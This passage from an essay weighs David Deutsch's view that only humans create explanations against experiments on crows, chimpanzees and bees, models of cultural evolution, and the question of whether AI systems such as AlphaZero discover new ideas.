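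A later experiment found that crows can judge an object's weight by watching how it moves in a breeze. They can also drop stones into a tube of water to raise the level and bring floating food within reach. In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014) found that crows chose sinking objects over floating ones and solid objects over hollow ones. The same crows failed with a U-shaped apparatus, in which a stone dropped into one tube raises the water in another through a hidden connection. A few months later, in *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, Logan, Jelbert and colleagues (2014) changed the task and reported the first success by any non-human animal. But a crow could pass by learning which tube makes the food rise, without knowing that the tubes are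 connected.

### The person behind the screen

Taylor, Miller and Gray tested whether crows think about causes they can't see. In *New Caledonian crows reason about hidden causal agents* (2012), eight crows fed from a box next to a hide, an enclosure where a person could stand unseen. To reach the food, a crow had to put its head where a stick could poke out of the hide. In one condition, the crow saw a person go into the hide, the stick poke out several times, and the person leave. In the other, the stick moved but nobody went in or came out. After this second condition, the crows inspected the hide and gave up probing for food more often than after the first. Taylor, Miller and Gray concluded that the crows took the person to be the cause of the movement. That would explain the difference, since whatever moved the stick might still be in the hide if nobody had left.

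If this is right, the crows did something close to explaining in Deutsch's sense, because they attributed the stick's movement to somebody they could not see. The Greek myth about winter also appeals to an unseen cause, but the crows' explanation is much better.

Critics soon proposed simpler accounts. Dymond, Haselgrove and McGregor, in *Clever crows or unbalanced birds?*, pointed out that all the crows went through the two conditions in the same order, with the visible person first, so they might have become more nervous as they saw more of the stick. Another group suggested that the person's departure had become a signal that the poking was over, in which case the crows need not have thought that the person caused it. Or perhaps the crows were afraid of people and took the stick as a sign that one was nearby.

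O'Neill, Linder and colleagues (2021) tried to settle the matter with 14 crows in *New Caledonian Crows and Hidden Causal Agents Revisited*. A motor moved the stick, so nobody could unconsciously move it differently in the two conditions. The experimenter wore a ski mask and a red jacket and walked with a slight limp so the birds wouldn't recognise a familiar person. For some crows, a recording of church bells replaced the person's arrival and departure. If the bells calmed them as much as the person did, they were probably responding to a signal.

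Four crows went through the original experiment. They inspected the hide about 8.7 times a minute after seeing the person leave and 11 times a minute when they had seen nobody. Four others went through the conditions in reverse order and inspected it 7.5 and 9.3 times a minute, respectively. Both differences are in the direction that Taylor, Miller and Gray would expect, but with only four birds in each group they could easily be due to chance. Individual crows also varied so much on ordinary days that the inspection rate may be a poor measure. O'Neill and colleagues concluded that their results neither supported nor refuted the original claim.

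Even a clear success would leave open whether crows can infer a force such as gravity. A person in a hide is out of sight, but crows have seen people before, whereas nobody has ever seen gravity. Taylor suggests testing, in very similar situations, whether an animal can infer an object it can't see, then a person or mechanism it can't see, and only then a force. If the animal failed only at the last step, researchers would have better evidence that forces were the problem.

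### Do chimpanzees look for the reason?

Povinelli and Dunphy-Lelii (2001), in *Do chimpanzees seek explanations?*, asked what an animal does when something familiar stops working. Völter, Lambert and Huber (2020), in *Do Nonhumans Seek Explanations?*, describe the experiment. Chimpanzees spent six months learning to stand a block upright on a platform for a reward. Five-year-old children learned the same task from a demonstration, spoken instructions and two practice attempts. Then the experimenter secretly swapped the block for one that looked identical but would not stand.

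None of the chimpanzees examined the new block. Eleven of the 18 children (61 per cent) inspected its underside at least once. Two children asked why it would not stand, and another two mentioned a physical cause. Povinelli and Dunphy-Lelii suggested that perhaps only humans develop an interest in why objects behave as they do, although they called their studies preliminary.

Völter and colleagues raise several objections. The children had been told the goal, so when they failed they had reason to suspect the block. The chimpanzees had learned a series of movements that led to food, so they may have blamed their own movements. They had also encountered faulty blocks in an earlier experiment and might have got used to them. In that experiment, the faulty blocks had slightly bevelled ends, and the chimpanzees explored them about as much as the children did. Povinelli and Dunphy-Lelii attributed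 this to the unfamiliar shape. Chimpanzees with a different upbringing might also be more inquisitive.

About seven of the children also never looked under the block, but that doesn't show that they can't make explanations. None of the chimpanzees looked, which is stronger evidence of an inability, but it comes from one odd task.

An experiment with human babies shows what a clearer success would look like. Völter and colleagues describe how babies under a year old saw a toy car apparently roll over an edge without falling, or apparently pass through a solid wall. Those who had seen the car float tended to drop it, and those who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang it. Each group did what would help explain the surprise it had seen. The babies could not yet talk, so an animal without language might be able to do the same.

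No animal has yet clearly formed and tested a conjecture. When keas and New Caledonian crows had to choose between tools that differed in weight or stiffness, they chose correctly only if they had been able to handle the objects beforehand. But learning that some of the objects would be useful as tools did not lead them to handle the objects in more informative ways. They seem to have picked up useful facts while exploring, without looking for them. Kakarikis, small New Zealand parrots, were more interested in a ball when a hidden bearing made it roll strangely than when it had a new colour or shape. They may have wondered why it rolled that way, or they may just like unusual movement.

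Völter and colleagues propose that exploration, to count as seeking an explanation, should follow an event that conflicts with what the animal knows, should bring no direct reward, and can include actions that help reveal the cause. Some animals give up part of a reward to get information they cannot use. But *To know or not to know?*, a review of such studies, concludes that the most convincing evidence comes mainly from one species, the rhesus macaque.

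### Chimpanzees that change their minds

A better case for animal criticism comes from a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. For *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) hid food and gave chimpanzees a clue about where it was. Each chimpanzee chose a location, received a second clue that favoured another one, and chose again. According to IFLScience's *Chimps Can Revise Beliefs When Confronted With Conflicting Evidence*, seeing the food was the strongest clue, a sound from the box was weaker, and traces of food near the box were weakest.

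*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), the abstract of a talk on this research, gives results for 15 chimpanzees in two experiments. They changed their choice more often when the first clue had been the weaker one. If the strength of the clues had made no difference, a result like this would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The chimpanzees were not simply following the latest clue, which would have made them switch every time, or stubbornly keeping their first choice, which would have meant never switching. Over the whole series, they made the rational choice two to three times as often as the other, so they were wrong between a quarter and a third of the time.

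The chimpanzees could also tell new information from old. Shaking the same box a second time had less effect on them than dropping another piece of food into it, 404 Media reports in *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*. They behaved as if they knew that repeating a clue should not make it more convincing.

The most interesting test gave chimpanzees what philosophers call an undermining defeater, information that removes a reason for a belief without supporting an alternative. A chimpanzee heard a rattle from a box and chose it. The experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In the visual version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it or, for comparison, a transparent screen. The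 22 chimpanzees switched their choice significantly more often when the experimenter had undermined their evidence.

*Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* points out that if you think there are tomatoes in the pantry and find none, you change your mind without having to think about your evidence. Melis and Monsó, in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, call this unreflective responsiveness and argue that many animals are clearly capable of it. But a stone does not show where the food is, so it matters only to somebody who connects it with the reason for choosing that box. Jan Engelmann, a psychologist who worked on the study, told Scientific American in *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the behaviour is very hard to explain without "some notion of reflection". Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal cognition and was not involved, agreed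 that it goes beyond simple emotional responses but left open what the chimpanzees' reflections consist of; they might think mainly in pictures.

The experimenter gave the chimpanzees a very short list of locations and supplied the evidence, so they did not have to come up with a new guess. But they seem to have rejected one option for a good reason, and the stone experiment may even have involved a small piece of explanation. A chimpanzee that understands the test thinks food is making the box rattle, realizes that a stone could make the same noise, and drops the idea.

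A cruder rule, to abandon a box when something hard comes out of it, would produce the same choices. To distinguish the two explanations, the experimenter could put food in a box while a chimpanzee watches, then take a stone out of the same box. The stone would explain a rattle, but the chimpanzee would have chosen the box because it saw the food. An animal following the cruder rule should abandon the box, while one that keeps track of its reasons should stay with it.

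Other animals have done less well on a related test. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, two-year-old children, dogs and pigs had to find a reward with the help of human informants. According to *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, one informant always indicated the right screen, and another did so only half the time. When the informants later pointed out a screen in a new way, neither the children nor the animals trusted the unreliable one any less. The subjects had to work out the defeater, that one informant was unreliable, for themselves over many trials. The two-year-olds failed too, so failing this test can't show that a species will never be able to do it.

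The chimpanzees may also take account of what others know. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* also describes an experiment in which 22 chimpanzees made a choice and then saw a competitor make the opposite one. They changed their minds more often when only the competitor had seen evidence than when only they had. The statistical evidence here is much weaker, since a result of this size would turn up by chance about one time in 23.

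### Could any experiment show that an animal understands a cause?

Povinelli has come to think that experiments of this kind can never show what researchers hope. He thinks chimpanzees notice regularities and act on them, but never think about unobservable things such as force or gravity to explain them. Vonk, who worked with him, describes this inability as a key difference between chimpanzees and people (Vonk 2020).

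Povinelli and Henley (2020), in *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences*, gave seven chimpanzees a new problem with ropes. Food sat on a sliding block with a peg at the front, and the experimenter draped a rope around the peg with both ends within the ape's reach. When the rope was tied in a loop, pulling any part of it brought the food closer, and the apes succeeded every time. When it was untied, they had to pull both ends at once, because pulling only one end pulled the rope off the peg. Only two of the seven got the food on their first attempt with the untied rope, and only one on the second. By the fourth attempt, five had worked out what to do.

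Povinelli and Henley argue that these five apes could have succeeded just by noticing that holding two ends works and holding one does not, without grasping how a rope transmits force. They think an account based on visible relations like this would fit any result the apes could have produced. To show that apes understand more, they argue, researchers would need a task familiar enough for an ape to make sense of, yet so unfamiliar that the ape's past experience can't help. Povinelli and Henley think there is no principled way to find such a task.

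Their argument is strong against any single task in which success means getting food. It is weaker against experiments that track which mistakes an animal makes, because different ideas lead to different mistakes. Neilands and colleagues call this signature testing. For example, a crow that thinks about force should take weight into account, while one that thinks only about contact should ignore it. The philosopher Marta Halina, whose book *Animal Minds* is about whether animals reason about unobservable causes, thinks the behavioural evidence often fits several hypotheses at once. She supports signature testing and greater use of neuroscience.

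In *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews recommends experiments that give animals the chance to look for an explanation of something odd, instead of asking them to predict what will happen. Völter and colleagues agree that success in such experiments would be harder to explain by learned associations, because the odd event is designed to differ from what the animal has learned to expect.

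The rope experiment is also relevant to Deutsch's remark about the next wolf. The seven chimpanzees were within a year of each other in age, had grown up in the same nursery, and had taken part in hundreds of studies over 17 years, so their circumstances were very similar. Yet four of them soon learned to go straight for both ends of the untied rope, while one called Megan twice took hold of both ends and then let one go. Small differences in genes or experience could explain this, so the result doesn't refute Deutsch, but it does show that his test rules out little in practice.

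### What would strain the inborn-program reply?

In its loosest form, the reply can explain any result. If an animal succeeds at a task, its genes contained a flexible enough program, and if it fails, its genes lacked one. Deutsch's own example has this weakness. He says dogs can't back out of a bush because they have no program for it, but also that an animal could easily have one. If a dog did back out, he could say that its ancestors had often got stuck. By his own standard, that is a bad explanation because it is so easy to vary.

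Explaining an animal's behavior by a genetic program works much better if someone says in advance what the program contains. "New Caledonian crows have a program for making contact with things" is a risky claim, and it correctly predicts that they will ignore weight when dropping objects on a platform. Deutsch's view that genes hold knowledge only about what affected their spread also limits what the program can contain. The chimpanzee results from Uganda fall well within this limit, since wild apes have always had to find food from conflicting clues.

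A defender of the reply can avoid the limit by proposing a more general program. Cats may well inherit a program that makes them try new actions on unfamiliar objects, notice what happens and drop whatever fails, but such a program makes and tests guesses. Calling it inborn does not show that it is uncreative, because Deutsch thinks humans also inherit the program that makes them creative. Deutsch would need to show that the cat's program never produces an explanation, however many new actions it tries. Patel's cat gives no reason to think the program does produce explanations, because the cat could succeed without any idea of why the door opened.

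The box with a magnet under the table would make a good test, because no crow's ancestors needed to know that one object can hold another shut through a tabletop. Suppose a crow finds that the lid won't open and drags the box to another part of the table, where it does open. That might be luck. But suppose the crow then drags the box back, finds it shut again, and looks under the table at that spot, even though there is no food in the box. The next day it meets a stuck drawer that looks nothing like the box, and it checks for a magnet before pulling. The crow would have made a new guess about an unseen cause, tested it, and applied it to something else.

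The experiment would need more than one crow, and it should count only each crow's first attempt with the drawer, since later successes might come from practice. If ten crows each chose between two places to look, the chance of all ten choosing correctly the first time by luck would be one in 1,024. Deutsch could still say that crows inherit a habit of looking under things, so a control group with no experience of the magnet should be tested with the same drawer.

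No published experiment comes close to this. Several animals have found solutions that were new to them, and chimpanzees seem able to reject a belief when they lose their reason for it. The evidence that any animal thinks about unseen causes is much weaker, and comes mainly from eight crows and a disputed result. Deutsch may be right about animals, but he is much more confident than the experiments justify.

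If crows passed the magnet test, he could still claim that there is a threshold and put crows above it. To refute that claim, someone would have to show that the same crows could explain magnets but not some other things, even with unlimited time and help with memory.

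## Do humans differ from other animals in kind or in amount?

Few people dispute the large gap between a crow that drops stones into a tube to raise the water and a person who can explain why the water rises. Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* that the mental difference between people and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". Psychologists still disagree about whether he was right and about what changed in our ancestors to produce the gap.

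### A new way of representing the world

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli answered Darwin in *Darwin's mistake* (2008). They accept that animals notice relations they can perceive, such as one stone being bigger than another or two shapes matching, but they think only humans reinterpret such relations in terms of the roles that things play. For example, a key and a password both let the right person in and keep everyone else out. To see that resemblance, one has to compare two relations and ignore almost everything about how the objects look. On this account, the same ability lies behind analogies, ideas about what other people believe, and ideas about unseen causes such as gravity.

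This would give Deutsch a plausible candidate for what separates people from animals, because a mind that could represent only perceivable relations could not explain what it sees in terms of unseen things.

Researchers often use pairs of shapes to test whether animals can compare relations. An animal sees two identical shapes and then has to choose another identical pair over a mismatched one, with none of the original shapes appearing again. Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), report that chimpanzees have solved such problems after learning tokens for "same" and "different", and that crows and their relatives have also solved some. But Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli had already argued that an animal could pass these tests without comparing relations. An identical pair contains less variety than a mismatched one, so the animal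 could choose the pair with the same amount of variety as the first.

One bonobo's responses to spoken requests are harder to explain away. It could tell "put some water in the coke" from "put some coke in the water", which use the same words but swap the roles of the water and the coke. Yet it had trouble when asked to give Kelly the peas and the sweet potatoes. The roles in that request are easy, but there is one more thing to remember. If the bonobo's main problem had been with roles, it should have done worse on the requests about water and coke.

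### More of what other animals have

Cantlon and Piantadosi think that the bonobo had too little information capacity, and that other animals do too wherever humans outdo them. They define information capacity as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts. In their view, human genes increased this capacity without adding a new mental module. The human brain is certainly bigger. According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, a chimpanzee's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, would cover one sheet of typing paper if flattened, and a human's would cover four.

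The theory makes three predictions. Animals should have some success even at tasks that supposedly require a uniquely human ability. Humans should do better than animals even at simple tests of learning and memory. And small increases in capacity should sometimes make a big difference to what a mind can do.

There is good evidence that animals can partly succeed and that people learn faster. In one task, the subject has to find food under whichever of three objects is the odd one out. Chimpanzees needed about 2,200 trials to get this right 90 per cent of the time, monkeys about 3,500, and children aged three to five about 200. In a test of tapping out sequences from memory, baboons managed up to four items and people six. But Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli could accept all of this, since a new kind of representation might well make people learn faster too. The case that humans differ in capacity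 therefore depends mostly on whether a small increase in capacity can have a big effect.

### Why four items might matter

A learner who can remember only three letters will never notice that ABAB repeats, because neither AB nor ABA contains a repetition. Cantlon and Piantadosi explored this with a computer model that searches for short programs to describe a sequence, such as "abb" three times for "abbabbabb". If some program is shorter than the sequence, the sequence has a pattern that a learner could find. The researchers compared every possible sequence with the shortest program that would produce it. Short sequences generally had no shorter program, so even an ideal learner could only memorise them. Patterns became detectable once the learner could use more than four or five items.

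The exact number depends on the operations the model starts with, since a learner with a very short instruction for "say it twice" would benefit from shorter sequences. It is also unclear whether chimpanzees fall below that number. After a year of practice at remembering where numerals had flashed on a screen, chimpanzees did about as well as people with five numerals. With six, they scored 65 per cent and people scored 80. In a card-matching game, however, chimpanzees could keep track of fewer than four cards, compared with 12 for people.

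Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a theorem from the 1960s about machines that check whether a string of letters obeys a rule. Some rules need only a fixed amount of memory, however long the string is. For example, one binary digit is enough to check whether a string contains an even number of *a*s. But to check whether a run of *a*s is followed by equally many *b*s, a machine can keep a count, which takes 10 binary digits for a thousand *a*s and 20 for a million. The theorem states that a machine whose memory grows more slowly than $\log\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the string, can check only the rules that a fixed memory could check, so there is a jump between the rules that need only a fixed memory and the rules that need more.

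The jump in the theorem does not separate chimpanzees from people, though. Even for a string of $10^{80}$ letters, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, $\log_2\log_2 n$ is only about eight, and any brain stores far more than eight bits. The theorem depends on whether memory keeps growing with the task, and no brain's memory does that by itself. A person with nothing to write on is therefore on the same side of the jump as a chimpanzee. She crosses it when she has a pencil and as much paper as she needs, which is much closer to Deutsch's picture than to an explanation based on brain size.

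Deutsch allows universal explainers any amount of memory, so apes would already qualify if they lacked only capacity. He would presumably say that an ape with a notebook would have no idea what to write in it. The tokens for "same" and "different" are modest evidence against this. Like notes, they spare a chimpanzee from holding a whole relation in mind, and they let chimpanzees solve new problems, but people chose the tokens and taught the chimpanzees to use them.

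### What culture adds

Dean, Laland and colleagues published an experiment in 2012 that supporters of two different theories now use as evidence. They gave groups of capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and children a puzzle box with three stages, each with a better reward than the last. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that some chimpanzees and capuchins learned one- and two-stage solutions from others, but only the children, aged three and four, learned the full three-stage solution. They conclude that the longest solution contained too much information for the animals.

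Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, point out that success was closely correlated with how much the subjects imitated, taught and gave spoken instructions to one another, both within each species and between species. The two explanations can both be true, because a teacher can break a task into pieces small enough for a pupil to remember. An experiment could separate them by letting chimpanzees master each stage before they saw the next. If capacity was the obstacle, this should help them a great deal, even without more teaching or imitation.

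After reviewing research on tools, memory, problem-solving, social life and communication, Laland and Seed found no single ability that is unique to humans and explains our success by itself. They think human abilities have improved one another. For example, language makes it easier to teach someone to use a tool, and a child who realises that other people have intentions learns words more easily. This happens as each child grows up, as a culture develops and as genes evolve, so people would have seemed less exceptional 50,000 years ago. Culture doesn't explain the whole difference, because apes raised by humans do better on tests than other apes but still much worse than people.

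Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024) that accumulation is common in nature, although many researchers had thought that only human culture accumulates improvements. For example, when a young leafcutter ant queen leaves home, she takes some of her colony's fungus to start a new farm, so the ants inherit changes in the fungus that are not in their own genes. Morgan and Feldman think such systems eventually run into limits, whereas human culture seems able to keep changing forever. One reason may be that people can plan and pass on long sequences of actions, with smaller goals inside larger ones.

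This is close to what Deutsch means by a jump, but the claim is weaker because a culture, like the circuits of AND and OR gates, could keep changing forever and still never reach everything.

### How a gradual cause can have a sudden effect

Suppose a certain way of making a fish-hook has 20 steps. Each maker teaches three children, and a child who gets any step wrong ends up with a useless hook. If children learn each step correctly 94 per cent of the time, only 29 per cent of them learn all 20, so each maker has 0.87 successors on average. If there were 1,000 makers to begin with, about one would be left after 50 generations. If children learn each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, each maker has 1.08 successors, and after 50 generations there would be about 38,000 makers. More generally, when each maker teaches $m$ children a craft with $s$ steps, and they learn each step with probability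 $p$, the craft lasts only if

$$m \times p^{s} > 1.$$

The two peoples' children differed by one percentage point, but an archaeologist who dug up the hooks would find that the craft had died out in one place and spread everywhere in the other. She might easily conclude that only one of the peoples had the ability to make hooks.

Supporters of the degree view can point out that this requires nothing new in anybody's mind, and supporters of the threshold view that the effect is all-or-nothing. However, the threshold depends on how many steps a craft has. A hook with five steps would last if children got each step right a little over 80 per cent of the time, while one with 40 steps would require more than 97 per cent. As children get better at copying, crafts with more steps become possible, but at no point do all crafts become possible at once.

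That would change if learners could correct their mistakes. A girl who knows that the barb stops the fish from slipping off will notice if she has put it on backwards. Even if she copied that step wrong, she can fix it and teach it correctly to her pupils.

### Did creativity evolve for copying?

Deutsch thinks creativity originally evolved to let people learn behaviour from others by guessing its purpose. His 2019 essay describes a man cutting a groove in wood and gathering dry kindling to put in it. A child watching would also see him cough, scratch his arm and sit facing the river. She can't copy everything, and she can't tell just by looking which actions matter, so she has to guess what he is trying to achieve and how each action helps. Once she realises that the kindling is there to catch fire, she can use a different dry plant.

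On the podcast *Strange Loop*, Deutsch said that when an idea passes from one person to another, the recipient does all the difficult work.

Children don't passively receive knowledge from adults, and everyone ends up with a slightly different version of their native language. Memes are ideas and habits that pass from one individual to another. The ability to explain would have spread because it let people inherit useful memes, and invention was a by-product.

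Deutsch's argument requires animals to copy in a different way from humans. In *The Evolution of Creativity*, a chapter of his 2011 book, he argues that an ape can copy only actions whose meaning it already knows, and that it connects them by statistics rather than by discovering how they work together. In the 2019 essay he cites the primatologist Richard Byrne, whose *Imitation as behaviour parsing* (2003) proposed that great apes can learn elaborate skills partly by imitation and through a purely mechanical process. An ape that watches a skill many times can pick out which actions recur, in what circumstances and with what results. It would leave out a cough, because the cough wouldn't happen every time.

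Deutsch cites Byrne to support his claim that apes can copy only very limited behaviour this way. But *Imitation as behaviour parsing* concludes that an animal may be able to imitate complex, novel behaviour without any idea of what others are thinking, and suggests that parsing may have to come before any guess about intentions or causes. This contradicts Deutsch's claim that nobody could imitate such behaviour without understanding what its parts are for.

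He can find better support elsewhere in Byrne's work. Byrne and Russon say that great apes can handle fewer levels of planning than humans, although that sounds like a difference in amount. *From parsing actions to understanding intentions* (Byrne, 2012) suggests that true causal reasoning may depend on language. Byrne's later book *Evolving Insight* distinguishes a "pretty good" understanding, which we share with other apes, from a deeper one that only humans have.

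People can sometimes copy an action without understanding what it is for. If an adult taps a box before raking out a reward, children often copy the tap, though it does nothing, while chimpanzees leave it out. The children copy more faithfully but seem to understand the box less well. *The direct perception hypothesis* argues that perceiving what somebody intends gets in the way of copying them precisely. Deutsch could answer that the children are guessing at a purpose, since they assume the adult has a reason for tapping. Laland and Seed describe a similar explanation, in which children from about the age of three expect a demonstrator to show them something useful. But the children still pass on the tap without knowing its purpose, and a culture could preserve a useful technique in the same way.

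A culture can even improve a technique like this. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex and colleagues (2019) asked people to adjust the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each person saw some of the previous person's results. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the last people understood the wheel no better than the first. Guessing at purposes must often help, especially when a learner sees something only once or twice, but Deutsch has not shown that it is the only way to pass on a complex culture.

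The psychologist Susan Blackmore reverses his order of events. She argues in *Memes, minds and imagination* that the ability to imitate came first, and that human creativity resulted from memes evolving once there were imitators to spread them. On her account, our ancestors could have started a culture without being able to explain anything.

### Animals that learn what they did not invent

The standard example of a complex skill in wild apes is how gorillas fold nettle leaves to eat them safely. *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* points out that gorillas with no experience of the technique have since invented similar ones, so wild gorillas may not be copying it. To show that animals copy know-how, researchers need a skill that the animals don't invent on their own.

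Two experiments in 2024 met this condition. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges and colleagues gave bees a box containing sugar water. To reach it, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one. Bees without a demonstrator never opened the box. The experimenters could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding them for the blue tab as well. But a third of the bees that fed alongside a demonstrator learned to open the box without ever getting a reward for the blue tab.

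In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups, 66 chimpanzees in total, a puzzle box and everything they needed to open it. None succeeded in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill.

Deutsch can say that these animals already knew how to push and pull things and learned only a new order for these actions. Some evidence about gestures favours this. Apes often copy a person's movements inexactly; an ape might, for example, cover one ear after seeing somebody cover both. *Great ape gestures* suggests that such demonstrations may merely remind apes of gestures they used to make. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development*, however, takes the same kind of experiment as direct evidence that apes can imitate bodily actions, though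 less accurately than children.

*Able-Bodied Wild Chimpanzees Imitate a Motor Procedure Used by a Disabled Individual* describes wild chimpanzees that took up a disabled chimpanzee's way of scratching itself with a vine. It concludes that they could not simply have been choosing among actions they already performed.

Bruce Nielson has a more basic objection. Deutsch holds that all animal knowledge is in the genes, but he also accepts that animals have memes, which, as Nielson points out, are by definition outside the genome. Bees, for example, don't inherit the knowledge that the blue tab comes before the red one.

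Deutsch could reply that this knowledge came from people, since the experimenters designed the box and trained the first bees. That is a good reply, because the bees show only that an animal can receive knowledge from outside its genes, not that it can create any. But nobody taught the disabled chimpanzee to scratch itself with a vine. It found a new method, and others learned from it. The method seems to be a small piece of knowledge that came from neither biological evolution nor a human mind. This knowledge need not be explanatory, since a chimpanzee can use the vine without knowing why it works.

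### The long stasis

On *Strange Loop*, Deutsch said that Neanderthals and *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, must also have been creative, because their technology had so many parts that needed to fit together. He thinks creativity may be one or two million years old. But if our ancestors could already create any explanation, we would expect them to have made rapid progress, and they made almost none for a very long time. For example, people made stone hand axes to much the same basic design for over a million years.

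Deutsch accepts this and bases his theory of copying on it. In a typical generation nobody benefited from any new invention, so natural selection cannot have favoured people for being inventive. Children must have been full of ideas and criticism, or they could not have learned to speak. But he thinks cultures suppressed new ideas by training children so thoroughly that they came to dread anything new. In his view, even the later societies that burned people for heresy were less efficient at preventing innovation than these earlier cultures.

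Some of the delay needs an explanation of this sort. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and most of its inventions date from the last few thousand years. Nobody thinks brains improved enough in that time to account for the difference. So people who hold the degree view also have to explain why minds much like ours invented so little for so long.

The trouble with suppression is that it would have had to work almost everywhere. Suppose 100 separate groups existed for 250,000 years, or 10,000 generations. Together they would have had to suppress their children's ideas a million times. If suppression failed only once in 100,000 times, ten groups would have escaped. Deutsch thinks some did, but that every creative society before the Enlightenment destroyed itself by obstructing its own ability to solve problems. He then needs to explain why none of them lasted, as well as why they were so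 rare.

Deutsch's account is also easy to vary. Suppression could explain a stasis of ten thousand years or of ten million, and archaeologists can't readily distinguish a society that forbade new ideas from one that had none. A simpler possibility is that *Homo erectus* had a bounded form of creativity and had reached its limit. Deutsch infers from the complexity of its tools that it was fully creative, but if Byrne is right about parsing, complex skills alone don't prove that.

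Other explanations rely on the number of people and on how much they already knew. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled the effect of population in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Everyone in his model tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better, through luck or a good idea. If there are $N$ learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

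$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(\ln N + 0.577),$$

where $\alpha$ measures how far a typical learner falls short of the best person and $\beta$ measures how much learners vary. If $\alpha$ is seven times $\beta$, the skill improves in groups of more than about 620 and decays in smaller ones. The people in both groups have exactly the same minds.

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. The few thousand people there later stopped making bone tools and gave up fishing. Henrich attributed these losses to the small size of the population, but critics dispute that explanation.

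Deutsch agrees that population matters but denies that it has ever been the biggest factor, and he gives ancient Athens as his example. Athens shows that a large population is not enough, because far more people lived elsewhere and achieved less. But the Athenians could write, and their ships brought them ideas from all over the eastern Mediterranean. Their success is good evidence that open debate helps people who have a lot of knowledge to work with, but weaker evidence about what held back a band of a few dozen people with no writing.

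Knowledge may also have accumulated slowly because there was so little of it to build on. Suppose people invent things by combining two techniques they already have, and one pair in a thousand gives something useful. A group with ten techniques has only 45 pairs to try, and probably none of them is useful. With 100 techniques there are 4,950 pairs and about five inventions, and with 1,000 there are nearly 500,000 pairs and about 500 inventions. Deutsch argues that as soon as people began to innovate, their innovations would have led to more. That happens in this example too, but a group could remain at ten techniques for a very long time before it invented anything.

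The stasis therefore doesn't refute the threshold view, since small populations and a lack of earlier inventions could have held back universal explainers, with or without suppression. But it weakens a natural argument for that view, that only a difference in kind could separate a species that builds telescopes from one that fishes for termites. People with brains like ours lived for most of our history without anything close to a telescope. Most of the visible difference between humans and chimpanzees built up long after the supposed threshold, so its size is little evidence of how different the two kinds of mind were at the start.

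## Have AI systems created explanations?

Unlike the chimpanzee with the vine, every AI system runs a program that people wrote, and Deutsch credits those people with what the system finds.

### Whose idea was it?

In 2022 Patel asked Deutsch about a hypothetical deep-learning program that studies financial market history and makes its owner a trillion dollars. Deutsch compared it to the paperclip, whose inventor could make a fortune from the value of the idea rather than the bent wire. Likewise, he argued, if a machine profits from trades too complicated for anyone else to look for, the value comes from its designer's idea of how to look for them.

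Deutsch says much the same about walking robots in his 2011 book. Programmers give a robot a program for moving its legs, make random changes to the program, and keep the versions that make it walk best. After many rounds the robot walks well, apparently through a kind of evolution. Deutsch suspects that the programmers supplied the knowledge themselves when they designed the legs and chose a programming language suited to the task. He proposed a test in which the robot's program starts as random numbers, in a language designed for another purpose. If that robot ever learned to walk, it would show that he is wrong. The podcast episode *Deutsch's Theory of Knowledge* also discusses whether this sort of algorithm creates knowledge.

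The answer seems to depend on how much the programmers leave for the program to find. If a four-legged robot already has a good command for stepping with each leg, the program only has to find the best order. There are 24 orders, and the programmers could have tried them all in an afternoon. If the robot instead has 12 motors, each of which needs one of ten settings at each of 20 moments in a stride, there are $10^{240}$ possible strides. The programmers still deserve credit for designing a good search, but none of them knew which stride it would find.

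Patel objected that modern systems start out almost blank. He cited AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Deutsch accepted that such a program might work things out for itself in chess, but not in the economy, where he said most value comes from new knowledge. He gave the example of the smartphone, which somebody had to think people would want when most people thought it would fail. "An AGI could have that idea, but no AI could," he said.

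His concession about chess matters more than he seems to have noticed. If AlphaZero can work out good moves for itself, its designers don't automatically deserve credit for everything it finds. Later research makes this harder to deny. 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), drawing on a book by the science journalist Grace Huckins, describes how Been Kim of Google DeepMind looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players did not have. Kim picked out several, checked that a weaker network could learn them, and showed grandmasters positions from games in which AlphaZero had used them. Afterwards the grandmasters solved more of the problems correctly, and their comments suggested that they partly understood what the machine was doing. AlphaZero's programmers cannot have put these ideas in, because even grandmasters had to learn them from the machine.

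AlphaZero's ideas may still be know-how rather than explanations. AlphaZero gave no reasons for its moves, so Kim had to extract the ideas and grandmasters had to make sense of them. Kim admits that a scientist would hardly be satisfied with solving problems by a method they couldn't explain to colleagues.

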